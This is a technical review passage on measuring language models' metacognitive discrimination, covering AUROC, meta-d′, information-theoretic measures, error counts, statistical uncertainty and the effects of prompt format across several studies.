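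The correction matters more in comparisons between tasks. GPT-5's AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across tasks, while its ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87. Across all nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and *d′* had a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC and the ratio can give opposite rankings when both the model and the task differ. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77). A reader who compares AUROCs from two papers that tested different models on different questions could therefore rank the models wrongly.

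These results are weak evidence about whether capability or release date improves monitoring, because they cover only three models, all from different developers and with no older versions for comparison. GPT-5 also reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off.

### What the ratio assumes

Meta-*d′* depends on the assumptions of signal detection theory. In the standard form, these are that the task has two possible answers, that the signals for both have normal distributions with the same variance, and that confidence depends on the strength of the signal. If a model's errors come partly from misleading questions, as in the example above, the resulting confident errors will lower the ratio as if the model's monitoring were poor.

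Even when the task is suitable, the ratio still depends somewhat on accuracy, as Guggenmos (2021) found in simulations and human data in *Measuring metacognitive performance*. In Rahnev's comparison of 17 measures, the ratio overcorrected slightly, falling by an average of 0.18 standard deviations as tasks became easier. Rahnev also tested a simpler correction, which divides the observed AUROC by the value signal detection theory predicts. It overcorrected more, by 0.39 standard deviations. Both corrections were much better than leaving AUROC uncorrected.

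The ratio also rose slightly when Rahnev recoded people's ratings to make them more confident overall. This could matter for language models, which often give nearly all their answers a confidence close to 100. Two models that monitor themselves equally well could have different ratios because one gives higher confidence ratings.

### Free-form answers and metacognitive information

Many questions, such as naming a country's capital, have no fixed pair of possible answers, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate *d′*. A common workaround is to treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two possibilities and the model's confidence as its response. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that this fails because *d′* and meta-*d′* then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 however well the model monitors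 itself. An earlier version of the paper used this ratio, but Cacioli has since replaced it.

His replacement comes from Dayan, who proposed measuring how much a confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. If a share *p* of the answers are correct, the uncertainty before seeing any confidence ratings is the entropy

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

measured in bits. It is 1 bit when half the answers are correct, and it falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. The researcher then calculates the same quantity separately for the answers at each confidence level and averages the results, giving more weight to levels with more answers. The difference between the two figures is the information that confidence provides.

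Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. It gives high confidence to half of its answers, of which 80% are correct, and low confidence to the rest, of which 20% are correct. The uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is 1 bit without the confidence rating and 0.72 bits with it, so the rating provides 0.28 bits of information.

A very accurate model leaves little uncertainty for its confidence to remove, so Dayan suggests two ways to adjust the result. One divides it by the information that an ideal observer with the same *d′* would provide, much as the ratio divides meta-*d′* by *d′*. The other divides it by the entropy, which gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes. The same confidence ratings can look excellent or poor depending on the adjustment. In a worked example in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, an observer with a *d′*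 of 1.05 provides 0.14 bits, which is 2.5 times as much as the ideal observer provides but only 16% of the total uncertainty.

Only the second adjustment works for free-form answers, because the first needs *d′*. Cacioli uses the second and calls the result normalised metacognitive information. This measure doesn't assume normal distributions, and it works with any number of possible answers.

However, the second adjustment doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. For the ideal observer, confidence removes about 6% of the uncertainty at a *d′* of 1 and about 32% at a *d′* of 3, though monitoring is equally good at both. A more accurate model could therefore score higher on this measure without monitoring itself better. Dayan also shows that the score rises when an observer makes good use of more confidence levels, so researchers should group confidence in the same way for every model.

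### A less accurate model with more informative confidence

Cacioli tested four small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another set of factual questions without answer options. He used the average log probability of the tokens in an answer as its confidence and sorted the answers into eight levels of confidence. The table shows the main results.

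| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the least accurate model has the most informative confidence, and the most accurate model has the least informative. An ideal observer's confidence would be more informative at higher accuracy, so the way accuracy raises AUROC can't explain this result. The reason could be that the errors more accurate models still make are harder to detect.

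But there is little evidence of a general pattern. With only four models, the rank correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and metacognitive information on TriviaQA could easily be due to chance. On Natural Questions, the correlation is zero, and the instruction-tuned Llama model does best.

Cacioli had reported a perfect inverse relationship on TriviaQA, but withdrew the claim after finding that his automatic scoring had often marked correct answers as wrong when they were part of a longer sentence. After he fixed the problem, the accuracy of Mistral, which gave the longest answers, rose by 13.3 points, and it fell from first to third place on metacognitive information. When people checked further responses, they judged 18.4% of the answers rejected by the new scoring to be correct, and this share varied between models. Scoring errors like these can affect a ranking more than the choice between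 AUROC and metacognitive information, which rank the four models in the same order on both datasets.

Changing a model's accuracy without changing its questions gives a better test of whether accuracy affects the measure. Cacioli did this by raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, and accuracy fell for all four models. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, metacognitive information varied by less than 0.03 for three of them. For the fourth, the base version of Llama 3, it rose by about 0.1, meaning that the model's confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell.

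Cacioli also calculated how accurate each model's TriviaQA answers would be if a user accepted only the half with the highest confidence. The base Llama model's accuracy would rise by 26.3 points, from 47.8% to 74.0%, while Gemma's would rise by only 17.4 points, from 62.7% to 80.1%. The base model's confidence is more useful for finding its errors, but Gemma's accepted answers would still be more accurate.

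## How few errors leave the ranking uncertain

A very accurate model makes so few errors that its confidence in one or two of them can determine whether it appears to discriminate better than another model. This problem affects Nazzal's pilot study, a single-author preprint that concludes that newer or nominally stronger models should not be assumed to discriminate better. Four of the five models it tested made six errors or fewer.

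### Five models on one diagnostic question

In the study, models had to decide whether a patient's symptoms pointed to Alzheimer-type disease or to cognitive problems caused by depression. Nazzal generated 45 short case descriptions, or vignettes, from a list of clinical features. For example, gradual decline and poor delayed recall favoured Alzheimer's, while low mood and poor sleep favoured depression. The evidence had five levels, from strongly favouring one diagnosis to strongly favouring the other. At each level, some vignettes were clear, some included conflicting signs and some left out useful information.

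Nine vignettes favoured neither diagnosis and so had no right answer. Each model answered the other 36 under three versions of the prompt, which gives 108 scored answers. The error counts in the table follow from the published accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
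| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano but had a lower AUROC. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano are both newer than those models, but GPT-5 had the highest AUROC and GPT-5 nano the lowest. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, made no errors. Calculating an AUROC requires both correct and wrong answers, so GPT-5.5 provides no evidence on whether stronger models are better at distinguishing the two.

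An AUROC can also be calculated by finding, for each wrong answer, the share of correct answers with higher confidence, and then averaging those shares. Each of GPT-4.1 mini's four errors therefore counts for a quarter of its score. If the model had got one more vignette wrong, its AUROC would have been about 0.83 if that answer had the lowest confidence, and about 0.63 if it had the highest. That range is more than twice as wide as the 0.087 gap between GPT-4.1 mini and nano.

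### Calculating the uncertainty

The standard error of an AUROC is roughly how much the score would typically vary if the researcher repeated the test with new questions of the same kind. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that needs only the AUROC (*A*) and the numbers of correct and wrong answers:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_c-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_w-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_c\,n_w}}$$

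$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

*Q*<sub>1</sub> estimates the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers both have higher confidence than one wrong answer, and *Q*<sub>2</sub> estimates the probability that one correct answer has higher confidence than two wrong ones. The formula includes these terms because the pairs are not independent. GPT-4.1 mini's 104 correct and 4 wrong answers form 416 pairs, but each wrong answer appears in 104 of them.

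For GPT-4.1 mini, *A* is 0.786, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.647 and *Q*<sub>2</sub> is 0.692. The three terms in the numerator are 0.168, 3.054 and 0.222, which add up to 3.444. Dividing by 416 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.091.

The small number of errors causes most of this uncertainty. With the same AUROC and ten times as many correct answers, the standard error would fall only to 0.087. With ten times as many errors instead, it would fall to 0.038.

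The next table applies the formula to all four models with an AUROC. The standard errors are calculated here from the published figures, and Nazzal does not report them. The formula assumes a particular shape for the confidence distributions of correct and wrong answers and treats the two differently, so the last column shows the result with their roles reversed.

| Model | AUROC | Standard error | Standard error, roles reversed |
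|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.919 | 0.037 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.873 | 0.052 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.786 | 0.091 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.644 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

The choice matters little for GPT-5 nano, which made 31 errors, but it doubles the standard error for GPT-5. GPT-5 made so few errors that the standard error is itself uncertain. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* compared the formula with a method that uses every individual score. The two methods agreed closely on most of 40 data sets and differed most on the two where one group had only 8 or 16 members.

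### Which differences are clear

The standard error of the difference between two independent AUROCs is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of about twice its standard error or more.

The difference between GPT-4.1 nano and mini is 0.087, with a standard error of 0.105. The 95% interval runs from about −0.12 to +0.29, so the pilot doesn't establish that nano, the smaller model, has the more informative confidence. GPT-5's lead of 0.046 over GPT-4.1 nano is also smaller than its standard error of 0.063.

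Because both models judged the same vignettes, the comparison could be more precise than this calculation suggests. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to reduce the standard error when two tests are used on the same patients and their AUROCs are correlated. But the correlation between the AUROCs of GPT-4.1 nano and mini would have to exceed 0.95 for the difference between them to reach the usual threshold. That is unlikely, since the two models did not even make the same number of errors.

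GPT-5 nano's low score is harder to attribute to chance. Its AUROC is 0.275 below GPT-5's (standard error 0.067) and 0.229 below GPT-4.1 nano's (standard error 0.076). The clearest difference in the pilot is thus between a large and a small model of the same generation, as the capability view predicts. The newer nano model also did worse than the older one, which supports Nazzal's warning about newer releases.

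However, GPT-5 nano was also 23 percentage points less accurate than the other two models. Under the signal detection formula, an ideal observer would have an AUROC of about 0.91 at 94.4% accuracy and about 0.68 at 71.3%, a gap of 0.23. Accuracy alone could therefore explain nearly all of both differences.

The repeated vignettes add to the uncertainty, because Hanley and McNeil's formula treats every answer as independent. In the pilot, a vignette that misleads a model in one version of the prompt may well mislead it in the other two. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula may similarly understate the uncertainty for medical scans if one patient contributes several lesions.

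In Nazzal's main analysis, GPT-4.1 nano has seven errors instead of six, with an AUROC of 0.876. Five came from vignettes with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and conflicting signs, and two from vignettes with moderate evidence for Alzheimer's and missing information. Each of these conditions had only three vignettes, so the seven errors came from at most five vignettes.

In the worst case, the three versions of a vignette would provide no more information than one, and the standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large. The standard error of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano would then be about 0.12, still less than half the gap. If the roles in the formula were also reversed, that standard error would rise to about 0.17, and even this gap would no longer be clear.

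Having so few errors also makes the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′*, which corrects for accuracy, less reliable. GPT-4.1 nano never mistook depression for Alzheimer's, and a false-alarm rate of zero makes *d′* infinite, so Nazzal used a standard adjustment that replaced the zero with 0.009. The resulting ratio of 0.31 would indicate poor monitoring, but it depends heavily on the adjustment, and Nazzal treats it as exploratory.

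### Why accurate models outgrow a benchmark

On a fixed set of questions, each improvement in accuracy removes some of the errors that researchers need to measure discrimination, and GPT-5.5's perfect score is an extreme case. The most accurate models are therefore the hardest to compare, even though they matter most for judging whether newer or more capable models discriminate better.

*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, an October 2026 preprint by Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, had the same difficulty with a more varied set of questions. It used 172 multiple-choice questions from Spain's entrance examination for specialist medical training, in both Spanish and English. GPT-6 Sol, a text-generating model, answered 171 correctly in each language.

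The researchers reported an AUROC only for models with at least five correct and five wrong answers. This excluded GPT-6 Luna, which made four errors in each language, and GPT-6 Sol. GPT-4.1 mini's result in Nazzal's pilot would not have met this requirement either.

GPT-6 Sol's one error may not have been an error. The question was about the most effective way to prevent hip fractures, and the official answer, set more than a decade ago, was physical activity. GPT-6 Sol chose bisphosphonates, a class of bone-strengthening drugs. Madrid-García and colleagues suggest that the official answer may not reflect current practice. An AUROC based on this one error would have been higher if the model had been less confident in an answer that may be right.

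Models with more errors had measurable but unstable scores. Among the three decision models with 86% to 93% accuracy, Jev had the highest AUROC in Spanish (0.904), followed by Clef (0.851) and Microsoft-Decision-1 (0.831). In English, Microsoft-Decision-1 was first (0.933), ahead of Jev (0.916) and Clef (0.789). Language may have affected the models differently, but each score is based on only 12 to 24 errors. Testing in just one language would have made the ranking look more certain than it is.

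### How many errors a comparison needs

Hanley and McNeil also calculated how many observations a study needs to detect a difference between two AUROCs. To distinguish 0.80 from 0.85, it needs 463 correct and 463 wrong answers from each model. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, if the two models answer separate sets of questions.

Benchmarks rarely produce equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The same method gives the following approximate requirements for each model at other accuracies, assuming both models are equally accurate.

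| Accuracy of both models | Errors needed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 463 | 926 |
| 70% | 269 | 897 |
| 80% | 208 | 1,040 |
| 90% | 161 | 1,610 |
| 95% | 141 | 2,820 |
| 99% | 127 | 12,700 |

The number of errors needed falls as accuracy rises, because each error can be compared with more correct answers. But errors become rare much faster than that number falls, so the number of questions needed grows steeply above 90% accuracy. A benchmark of 1,500 questions is large enough at 80% accuracy, where it yields 300 errors, but too small at 95%, where it yields 75. If the roles in the formula were reversed, 95% accuracy would require about 350 errors, or 6,900 questions.

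Larger differences can be detected with fewer errors. In the Atlas, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 each made about 80 errors, and their AUROCs differed by 0.09. The formula gives that difference a standard error of 0.03, or 0.04 with the roles reversed. The best evidence that newer releases discriminate better therefore withstands this objection, though only narrowly with the larger standard error.

Asking both models the same questions can reduce the number needed. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated sample sizes for comparing two medical tests given to the same patients in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. With a starting AUROC of 0.80 and a two-sided test, detecting a difference of 0.04 required between 225 and 919 patients with the disease and as many without it. Detecting a difference of 0.06 required between 100 and 404 in each group.

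The requirements were lowest when the two tests' results were strongly correlated and varied continuously, and highest when they were weakly correlated and fell into a few categories. Stated confidence often falls into a few categories too, because many models use only a few round numbers.

The savings may also be smaller for language models than for medical tests, because two models usually get different questions wrong. A better way to use the shared questions is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples of them, with repetition, and recalculates both AUROCs each time. This preserves any connection between the models' errors. When several versions of a prompt use the same vignette, the researcher can keep them together by sampling whole vignettes.

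### Harder questions

A harder test produces more errors from the same number of questions. Nazzal recommends adding vignettes close to the boundary between the two diagnoses, where GPT-4.1 nano made its errors. In the table of requirements, however, harder questions stop helping once accuracy falls to around 70%, because further errors leave fewer correct answers to compare them with.

Madrid-García and colleagues also used a harder test, RheumBench, which consists mostly of published case reports of rare diseases and conditions that resemble them. The models chose from lists of 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. In the 52 cases where the list included the reference diagnosis, GPT-6 Sol made 12 errors with a medium level of reasoning. That was enough for the researchers to calculate an AUROC, which was 0.872, with a 95% interval from 0.749 to 0.957.

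GPT-6 Luna was 13 points less accurate on these cases but had an almost identical AUROC of 0.876. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol made 13 errors and had an AUROC of 0.782, with an interval from 0.638 to 0.909. The intervals are too wide to show whether GPT-6 Sol discriminates better than GPT-6 Luna, or whether reasoning improves its discrimination. At GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on RheumBench, distinguishing an AUROC of 0.80 from one of 0.85 would take about 1,000 cases, nearly twenty times as many as the researchers had.

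## How prompt format changes which model looks better

A ranking of models by AUROC may depend on how the prompt asks for confidence. The prompt can ask for a number on a long or short scale or for a yes-or-no decision, and it can ask before or after the model answers. If some models handle a particular format better than others, the ranking partly reflects that difference. Testing on more questions makes the AUROC comparison more precise, but it doesn't show whether the models would rank the same way with a different format.

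### A number or a decision

Twenty of the 33 models in the Atlas also took a separate 524-item test, in which they had to decide after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Cacioli found a rank correlation of 0.00 between the models' AUROCs on the two tests. If both tests measured one general ability, models that discriminated well on one should tend to do so on the other.

With only two possible responses, AUROC has a simple form. If a model keeps a share *h* of its correct answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones,

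$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}(h-f)$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Thinking version of Qwen3 Next 80B each kept 96% of their wrong answers, so their AUROC would have been only 0.52 even if they had kept every correct answer. DeepSeek R1 instead withdrew 95% of its correct answers, so its AUROC could not exceed 0.53. Yet all three distinguished correct from wrong answers well in the Atlas, where they stated a number and scored between 0.745 and 0.769.

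Three Gemma 3 models showed the reverse. Their decisions to keep or withdraw answers passed Cacioli's check for a usable signal, but in the Atlas, their stated confidence was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs from 0.498 to 0.565.

The two tests used different questions, so the missing correlation can't be attributed to format alone. Some models also made very few errors on the keep-or-withdraw test (six for R1, 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), which makes their scores noisy and pulls any correlation towards zero. Asking the same questions in both formats would separate these causes. R1's withdrawals of correct answers don't depend on its six errors, however, and anyone who used only the keep-or-withdraw test would see R1 as a poor monitor because of those withdrawals.

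### The scale and tied confidences

Even when every prompt asks for a number, the range of the scale affects the result. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence on different scales, and added a smaller seventh model for part of the study. The questions came from a set of school mathematics problems, a set of common misconceptions, and MMLU.

On the usual confidence scale from 0 to 100, each of the six main models used 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

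The main comparison of scales used meta-*d′* instead of AUROC. Higher values mean better discrimination.

| Model | Scale 0–20 | Scale 0–100 | Scale 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

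Every model did best on the scale from 0 to 20. The top two models and the bottom one kept their places on all three scales, but Qwen3-235B ranked third on one, tied with Llama 4 Scout on another and ranked fifth on the other. The scale matters more when a reader compares results from different papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below Qwen3-235B on both the 0–20 and the 0–100 scale, but its 0–20 result is slightly higher than Qwen3-235B's 0–100 result.

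Some of the decline on the 60–100 scale may come from how the scores were converted. Dai and Wang rescaled every scale to run from 0 to 1 and, at one of their two thresholds, counted a confidence above 0.9 as high. That threshold is 90 on the 0–100 scale but 96 on the 60–100 scale, so a model that answers 95 on both would be counted as having high confidence on the first and low confidence on the second.

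They also report the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′*, which was again highest for every model on the 0–20 scale. But they calculated *d′* from confidence and correctness, the workaround that Cacioli has rejected, so the ratio doesn't separate monitoring from accuracy.

When a model repeats a few confidence values, it also creates ties, which pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose a model uses only two values, 95 and 80, and gives 95 for 97% of its correct answers and 87% of its wrong ones. If each correct answer is paired with each wrong one, about 85% of the pairs are tied. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 83% of the remaining pairs, but each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so the AUROC is only 0.55.

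This fairly describes what the user gets, since reviewing every answer with a confidence of 80 would catch only 13% of the errors. But a different scale or prompt might break some of the ties, so the model may have more information about its errors than this result suggests.

Tied confidence scores are especially common in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 TriviaQA questions. He publicly registered his predictions before the main test, which makes this single-author preprint more credible. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their usable responses a confidence of 95 or more. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683.

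The models' average confidence on a question tracked its difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50, so the models had some information about which questions were hard. But any one model's stated confidence reflected little of this information.

Cacioli also tried ten verbal confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models had answered most questions correctly under the numerical prompt, but under the verbal one, five of the seven fell below 5% accuracy and the other two rarely gave a usable response. The verbal prompt asked the models to classify "the answer above", with no reasoning, before they had given one. This may have led some models to classify their confidence without answering the question.

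These small models would look much less capable under the second prompt, and an AUROC based on only a few correct answers would be unreliable. Comparing them with a large model that followed the instruction would measure how well the models handle a confusing prompt.

### Stated confidence or token probabilities

The same ten classes caused no such collapse when the model answered first and rated its answer in a separate prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) used this method to test GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek-V3 model and Qwen3 Next 80B on 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each.

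The stated confidence ratings separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities of the chosen options did, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence still carried some information that token probability did not. When the models could later decline to answer, each measure helped predict which questions they would decline, even after accounting for the other.

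Because the two measures overlap so little, they can rank models differently. In Tao and colleagues' results, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was slightly ahead of the 4-billion one on stated confidence (0.71 against 0.69) but clearly behind on token probability (0.57 against 0.65). Whether discrimination appears to improve or decline with size between these two models therefore depends on the measure used.

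Researchers also have to choose how to convert token probabilities into a confidence. Kumaran and colleagues divided each option's raw score by a constant before applying softmax, and chose the constant that gave the best calibration. They write that this scaling leaves AUROC unchanged, which is guaranteed with two options but not with four.

Suppose the chosen option leads a single rival by 1 point on one question, with the other two options far behind, and leads all three rivals by 2.2 points on another. The model's confidence is 73% on the first question and 75% on the second. Dividing the scores by 4 changes these to 56% and 37%, which reverses their order. How often this happens depends on the model, so a fair comparison reports AUROC both before and after the conversion.

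Researchers may not be able to choose between token probabilities and stated confidence for recent commercial models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which developers provide token probabilities. OpenAI provided them for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5, and for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Google withdrew them after Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. A study that uses token probabilities for older models and stated confidence for newer ones would not be able to separate the effect of the method from differences between releases.

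### Before or after the attempt

Barkan and colleagues asked models for their confidence before they answered, while most of the other studies asked for it with or after the answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked both before and after, using the same questions. Each model estimated its chance of solving a problem before attempting it. It then worked through the problem step by step, saw its own answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

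The single-author study tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 500 mathematics problems, 400 logic puzzles and 750 TriviaQA questions. The table gives the AUROCs with the half-width of each 95% interval.

| Questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.500 ± 0.092 | 0.791 ± 0.085 | 0.719 ± 0.047 | 0.751 ± 0.048 |
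| Logic | 0.767 ± 0.057 | 0.695 ± 0.049 | 0.679 ± 0.055 | 0.690 ± 0.049 |
| TriviaQA | 0.656 ± 0.055 | 0.703 ± 0.046 | 0.567 ± 0.053 | 0.606 ± 0.051 |

In mathematics, Claude's confidence estimates before solving the problems were no better than chance, and GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead. Afterward, Claude had the higher AUROC, but the intervals overlap too much to say that it was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In logic, Claude's confidence was more informative before it attempted the puzzles than after, and it led GPT-5.4 only beforehand.

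Confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones well even when it is based only on the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated questions whose chance of a correct answer varied evenly from 0 to 1. Setting confidence equal to that chance, without looking at the answer, gave an AUROC of 0.83. So asking for confidence before the model answers doesn't by itself explain Claude's chance-level result in mathematics.

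Kale's results also raise a doubt about GPT-5.4's low score in the Atlas. On formal reasoning, its AUROC there was 0.539, which is 0.25 below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.788. The Atlas prompt didn't ask for any working. When Kale let the models work through the mathematics first, GPT-5.4 scored 0.751 and trailed by only 0.04.

The two studies used different questions, so we can't be sure that the format caused the larger gap. Still, GPT-5.4's low score in the Atlas may reflect its confidence in quick answers more than its general ability to recognise errors. Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same in both studies.

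### Prompts that help newer models more

Prompts cause the most trouble for comparing releases when they affect old and new models differently. One example comes from Hsiao's study, which tested models as judges of other texts instead of having them answer questions. In one part, ten commercial models decided whether each of 2,700 texts, such as summaries, was faithful to its source material, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

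The basic prompt explained how to use the confidence scale. A longer version also warned the model that it had been "consistently overconfident" in the past and told it to argue first that the text was faithful, then that it wasn't, before deciding. Hsiao measured accuracy with faithful and unfaithful texts weighted equally. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model.

| Models | Accuracy, basic prompt | Accuracy, longer prompt | Calibration error, basic prompt | Calibration error, longer prompt |
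|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older models | 81.1% | 79.4% | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| Five newer models | 81.9% | 82.5% | 11.0% | 7.9% |

The newer models were less than one percentage point more accurate than the older ones with the basic prompt and about three points more accurate with the longer one, mostly because the older models got worse. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 with the basic prompt (81.7% against 81.3%) but less accurate with the longer one (79.3% against 81.9%). The longer prompt improved calibration in both groups, but more in the older models, which went from slightly worse calibrated than the newer ones to better calibrated.

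Adding a warning to the prompt and asking for arguments on both sides each lowered the older models' accuracy when Hsiao tested them separately. The newer models' accuracy did not change with the warning alone, and it rose when the prompt also asked for arguments. Hsiao attributes this to newer flagships being better at following elaborate instructions, which is a real improvement but a different skill from recognising their own errors.

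This single-author study did not report AUROC, so it doesn't show that the longer prompt changed how the models rank on discrimination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only individual newer model whose accuracy gain was unlikely to be due to chance. Hsiao's group labels, "pre-2025" and "post-2025", are also misleading, because GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in the older group, came out in April and June 2025, and GPT-5.2, in the newer group, came out that December.

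A second part of the study comes closer to showing that the choice of method can create a trend. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, judged machine-written summaries that experts had already rated. When the models were asked to state their confidence, it matched the experts' ratings more closely with each release. When Hsiao instead asked for a rating and calculated a score from the token probabilities, agreement with the experts went up and down without a clear trend.

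The same could happen with AUROC. Suppose an older and a newer model both score 0.75 with a short prompt, and a long prompt lowers the older model's score to 0.69 without affecting the newer one. A study that used only the long prompt would find that discrimination improved by 0.06 between releases, while a study that used only the short prompt would find no change.

A fixed prompt can also hide progress. If a newer model's confidence becomes more informative when it weighs both sides of a question, a prompt that allows only a letter and a number will miss that improvement. Testing thousands more questions would make the results more precise but wouldn't remove this distortion.

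### Reading the number from the response

Errors can also arise when a program extracts the confidence from a model's response. In the Atlas, the program looked for the word "Confidence" followed by a number. If it found none, it took the first standalone whole number from 0 to 100, and if that failed too, it recorded a confidence of 50. It rarely used this default for most models, but it did so for GPT-oss-120B on 980 of 1,500 questions, although that model never gave a confidence of 50 itself.

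The first version of the Atlas treated these values as real and gave the model an AUROC of 0.530. Without them, the AUROC is 0.800. Cacioli had cited the much higher score of the smaller GPT-oss-20B as evidence that training matters more than size, but he withdrew that argument after finding that a program's default setting had caused the larger model's low score.

The program filled in a default confidence of 50 for about 65% of answers, which accounts for the size of the error. Both answers in a pair had a real confidence in only about 12% of cases. In about 43%, both had the default, so they tied. In the rest, one had a real confidence and the other had the default. If nearly all real confidences were above 50, the answer with the real confidence ranked higher whether it was right or wrong, so the ranking of these pairs was no better than chance overall. Combining an AUROC of 0.80 for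 the 12% with 0.50 for everything else gives 0.54, close to the published 0.530.

Some reading errors matter less. On 82 questions, the program took a confidence from DeepSeek R1's reasoning that differed from the model's final one. Correcting these errors changes R1's AUROC only from 0.769 to 0.766.

### What a fair comparison reports

A change of prompt can also affect confidence without affecting AUROC. Nazzal's pilot study, for example, used two prompts that labelled the diagnoses with letters and a third that used their names. GPT-4.1 nano's average confidence was 3.2 points lower with the named options than with the reference version, which used letters, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. If confidence fell by the same amount on every answer, the ranking of answers by confidence would stay the same, and so would the AUROC.

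Pooling the versions is riskier. Suppose a model gives a correct answer a confidence of 80 and a wrong one 78 under one version, and both are three points lower under another. Each version alone has an AUROC of 1. When they are pooled, the correct answers have confidences of 80 and 77 and the wrong ones 78 and 75, so one of the four correct-wrong pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75. This could matter in the pilot, where correct answers scored only about five points higher in confidence than wrong ones after adjusting for other differences. Nazzal reports only pooled AUROCs, so the effect on them is unknown.

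A fair comparison therefore reports each model's accuracy, number of errors and AUROC separately for every version of the prompt. Accuracy is included because asking for confidence can change a model's answers as well as its confidence ratings, as Hsiao's and Cacioli's results show. The versions should vary not only in wording but also, at a minimum, in the length of the confidence scale and in whether they allow reasoning. If researchers adjust the prompt for each model, they should do so on questions outside the test, because choosing the best of several test results would inflate the score.

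Xia and colleagues propose measuring how much a model's confidence in the same answer varies when the prompt is reworded. For each answer, they take the standard deviation of the model's confidence across prompts, then average over all answers. They tested five ways to measure confidence in nine models and found that good calibration or discrimination did not guarantee stable confidence. Stable confidence is not necessarily useful either, since a model that always gives a confidence of 95 is perfectly stable but has an AUROC of 0.5. And if rewording the prompt shifts every confidence by three points, confidence becomes less stable but no less useful under any one prompt.

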